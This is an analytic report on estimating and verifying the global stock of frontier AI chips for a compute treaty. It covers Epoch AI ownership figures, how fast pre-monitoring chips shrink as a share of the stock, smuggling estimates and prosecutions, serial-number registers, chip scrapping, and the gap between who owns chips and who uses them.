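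In a material balance for the whole world, shipments cancel out, so today's stock of chips equals the opening stock plus later production, minus the chips destroyed. Factory inspectors can supply only the production figure. A balance for a single country or company would also require a record of every transfer in and out.

### Estimating the opening stock

Inspectors can count the opening stock in a packaging plant's storeroom, but the world's AI chips are spread over far more places. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers have a capacity above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s.

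Epoch AI's data on sales up to the end of 2025 give a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million are counted as traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other owners, some known and some not.

These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI gives the same total, about 20 million, in H100-equivalents, and the parts also match. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (the "hyperscalers") held 14.3 million of the 20.2 million at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world's AI computing power. Adding about 550,000 for the AI developer xAI and 800,000 for the cloud company CoreWeave gives roughly 15.7 million.

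Epoch AI estimated each company's share of the chips rather than locating them, so "traced" also overstates what it did. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It then divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, such as 21% of the revenue for Microsoft, and checks the result against each company's spending on equipment and buildings. An error of one percentage point in a company's share of the world total would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the size of Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical violation.

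The evidence for CoreWeave is better because the company has published its own numbers. It had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. The 197,000 added GPUs needed about 1,470 watts each, including their share of the power for the rest of the server and network. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts. Epoch AI divided this by the power that each newer chip needs and estimated that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs. At typical rental prices, the whole fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

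No such check exists for most of the 3.36 million held by others. They belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, to state-backed projects outside the United States and to firms such as Tesla, which says it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s in September 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these chips too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is their rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It assumes that the traced chips are where their owners say, which inspectors would have to check separately.

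Only about 15% of the 20.2 million are in data centers that Epoch AI has identified, though it looked only for large ones. Cooling equipment usually makes a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more identifiable in satellite images. One automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten think even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if their owners tried to hide them.

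However, monitors would have to search for old chips only once. Owners would declare their chips when an agreement began, and monitors would look for any undeclared ones. If production tracking worked perfectly from then on, no new chips could reach a hidden site.

### How long the old chips matter

The stock of uncounted chips keeps growing until counting starts. If the stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents grew 2.5-fold during 2026, close to the latest annual growth Epoch AI has measured, it would reach about 50 million by the end of the year, including 30 million made in 2026. That is plausible, since Nvidia alone accounts for an estimated 23 million.

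Suppose that perfect counting starts on 1 January 2027. The share of the stock that dates from before the count is then

$$\text{old share after } n \text{ years} = \frac{S_0}{S_0 + P_0\,(g + g^2 + \dots + g^n)}$$

where *S₀* is the opening stock of 50 million, *P₀* is the 30 million made in the last uncounted year, and *g* is the factor by which production grows each year. The formula assumes that no chip ever leaves service. To allow for retirement, the table also shows the result if every chip stops working at the end of the fifth year after the one in which it was made.

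| Years of counting | Production grows 2.5-fold a year, no retirement | The same, five-year life | Production grows 20% a year, no retirement | The same, five-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 16% | 15% | 39% | 37% |
| 3 | 6% | 5% | 28% | 24% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 21% | 13% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0 | 16% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0 | 5% | 0 |

If production grows fast, chips made before monitoring began fall below 5% of the stock in the fourth year. At 20% growth this takes ten years unless chips retire, and if production stayed at 30 million chips a year it would take 32 years. A treaty that capped production, as Scher and colleagues propose, would therefore make these earlier chips matter for much longer.

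The fast case may not last that long. Epoch AI finds that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. To sustain 2.5-fold growth, factories would have to make about 470 million H100-equivalents in 2029.

The table's percentages also measure computing power, which grows faster than the number of chips. Inspectors who have to find the chips themselves would therefore be dealing with old ones for longer than the percentages suggest.

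Monitors would know about most of the old chips, so the concern is the ones they can't account for. If 5% of the 50 million were unaccounted for, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten's million out of 20.2 million, the gap would be 2.5 million H100-equivalents. As a share of the total, it would fall below 1% within two years at fast growth and in about four years at slow growth. But it would remain 2.5 million until the chips wore out, enough for 25 violations of 100,000 H100s. Waiting therefore helps a monitor who worries about one side secretly getting ahead of the other, but it is much less help to one who worries that somebody could do a particular dangerous thing with a fixed amount of computing power.

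**Service life** is poorly known. Epoch AI thinks a typical AI chip lasts three to six years, but it does not subtract retired or failed chips, so its "stock" is a running total of sales. This makes little difference while production grows 2.5-fold a year, because chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of everything made. With constant production of 30 million chips a year, however, the stock would settle at 90 million if chips lasted three years and 180 million if they lasted six.

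Monitors should not rely on the five-year columns, because owners often retire chips when newer ones are cheaper to run, not when the old ones fail. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023 but will retire no chips in 2026 because customers still want older GPUs. An owner who could not buy new chips would have even more reason to keep old ones running.

### Smuggling and resale

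Smuggling makes estimates of who has which chips less accurate, but it does not affect the production count, because the chips were already counted at the factory. The best evidence of how often chips are smuggled comes from US export controls.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. This figure combines two estimates and has a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

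One estimate of chip smuggling starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for 89% of that total. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for errors in the allegations, then scales it up on the assumption that roughly a quarter of smuggling is detected. That fraction is a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI lets it range from 10% to 80%.

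The other estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors that journalists found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

Two earlier estimates are similar in size. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, extended the CNAS estimate for 2024 to the end of 2025.

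| Estimate | Covers | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 17,000–772,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | 2024–2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | 2024–2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

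The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it looks because they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale estimate uses CNAS's assumptions about vendors. Epoch AI also averages two estimates, which makes its combined interval narrower than the interval for either one. Averaging works well only if the errors are unrelated, but both estimates draw partly on the same reporting and probably count some of the same chips.

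Adding the smuggling interval to the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Chinese customers acquired openly puts China's total between 1.4 million and 2.7 million. If China declared its stock under a treaty and left out half a million H100-equivalents, outside estimates could not show that the declaration was false.

Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's work on chip imports finds that about 10% of the AI computing power made since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. Open purchases alone would account for 5.5% of the 2025 total, and adding the median smuggling estimate raises this to about 9%. The match is only rough because the periods may differ and the 10% figure measures where chips are located, while the 9% figure measures who owns them.

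Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the value per H100-equivalent were the same as in the largest US case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Different recording rules may explain some of the gap, as with Taiwan's exports.

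That largest case concerns servers from Supermicro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The indictment alleges that most of the servers ordered went to China, but it identifies only $510 million worth that did.

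Other cases are smaller. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes an alleged scheme to send $300 million of Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore using false paperwork. In June, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport intercepted 72 servers that the shipper had declared as computer components (OECD, *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport*, 2026). The shipment was worth $13 million, about 0.5% of the alleged Supermicro total.

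Prosecutions understate chip diversion by an unknown amount. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied six months of government records and considers its own count of diverted chips almost certainly too low.

Chips can also change hands without being smuggled. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Even when such deals are lawful, they make the manufacturer's record of the buyer less useful.

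### What a serial number can fix

The alleged shortfall at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how useful a register of serial numbers from the final test would be. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling, but allows that none of them may have gone to China.

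Inspectors with a list of the 136,000 numbers would not need to count every chip. If 37% of the chips were gone, asking to see ten chosen at random would reveal at least one missing chip 99% of the time. Inspectors could also use the list to check whether a GPU that later turned up in China had come from Megaspeed.

Inspectors would also need to read the identifiers inside the chips, because labels can be copied. Gregory Allen cited a report by The Information in written testimony to a US House committee, which said that smugglers had duplicated the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection. Inspectors who read only the labels would have found every server on their list. Inspecting two sites at the same time could also catch an owner who moved one set of chips between them.

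An identification number does not transmit the chip's location, even if nobody can copy the number. If an owner refuses access, or a company dissolves after taking delivery, the register holds only the last reported address.

### Breakage and scrapping

Some chips fail and others are shredded, so a register that never removed any would overstate the stock. But owners, like factories, could report working chips as broken. If, for illustration, inspectors accepted a failure rate of 3% a year without proof, an owner of a million chips could remove 30,000 from the register each year. Owners of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents could together remove 1.5 million a year.

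It would be practical for large cloud companies to meet the draft treaty's requirement for certified destruction, because they could collect failed chips and hand them over in batches. The requirement would be harder to enforce with small owners and second-hand dealers, and it could not account for chips that disappeared before the register began. Monitors would have to keep those chips in their estimate of the opening stock, even though some were probably thrown away years ago.

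### Location and use

Neither production records nor ownership records show where a chip is now or what it is computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes each chip to the company that controls it, wherever the chip is, and credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than the tenant.

Chip use and chip ownership differ greatly at the most important AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both companies owned very little of that hardware, so a register of owners would list most of it under Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used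 only 1 to 2.5 million of them. The rest served other Google products and cloud customers.

Companies can also rent chips in other countries without moving them. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which US rules generally allowed in early 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these chips, and even a perfect register of factory output, sales and addresses would list only their correct location and owner, not who was renting them.
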